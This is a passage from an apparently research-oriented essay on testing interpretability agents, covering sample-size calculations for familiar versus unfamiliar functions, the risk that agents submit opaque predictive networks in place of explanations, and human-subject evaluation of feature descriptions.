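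The number of functions needed depends on the size of the gap. Suppose the agent succeeds on a share p₁ = 0.8 of familiar functions and p₂ = 0.6 of unfamiliar ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each set needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04 ≈ 78

functions, or about 80 to be safe. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection.

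Two sets of 80 functions, with 30 queries per function, would take only 4,800 queries, so most of the effort would go into designing good pairs. Detecting a smaller gap would take many more functions. For a gap of 8 percentage points, about the average loss when Wei and colleagues hid the function names in CodeARC, each set could need around 600. Matching the functions in pairs should somewhat reduce the number needed, but using many functions from one template would raise it, because an agent that misses one would probably miss the others.

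This experiment would measure only the effect of familiarity, since both functions in a pair have short programs. A third set, made from small trained networks, could show how well the same agent does when no short program is known. Complexity would be much harder to match in that set, so a lower score would be weaker evidence about the effect of names.

### Good predictions without an explanation

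An agent could pass some of these tests without explaining anything. If a test only requires a program that predicts a function's outputs, the agent could train a small network on the answers to its queries and submit that. The predictions might be excellent, but researchers would then have to interpret the new network as well as the original.

A strict limit on the length of answers would fail any agent faced with a function that has no short description. Asking for several answers, such as one of ten words, one of a hundred words and a program of any length, and reporting how well each predicts the function's output would be more informative. An agent that predicts well only with the long program has learned something about the function that it cannot yet explain briefly. For a function with a simple name, the ten-word answer should predict almost as well as the program.

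Researchers can also test whether people learn anything from an answer, which doesn't require a correct description to compare it with. Boggust and colleagues gave 24 AI experts descriptions of features and asked them to write, for each feature, three phrases that should activate it and a similar phrase that should not. The score was the difference in activation between the similar phrase and whichever of the three activated the feature most. An answer submitted as a network would probably fail this test, because nobody could read the network and write the phrases.

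The participants did at least as well with the structured notation as with English on 9 of the 12 features. One of the exceptions was a feature that responds to days of the week in full sentences. The structured description gave only the category, so many people wrote a single word such as "Monday", which barely activated the feature. Every feature in the study had an accurate description in both English and the notation, so the experiment has not yet been run on features that are hard to describe.
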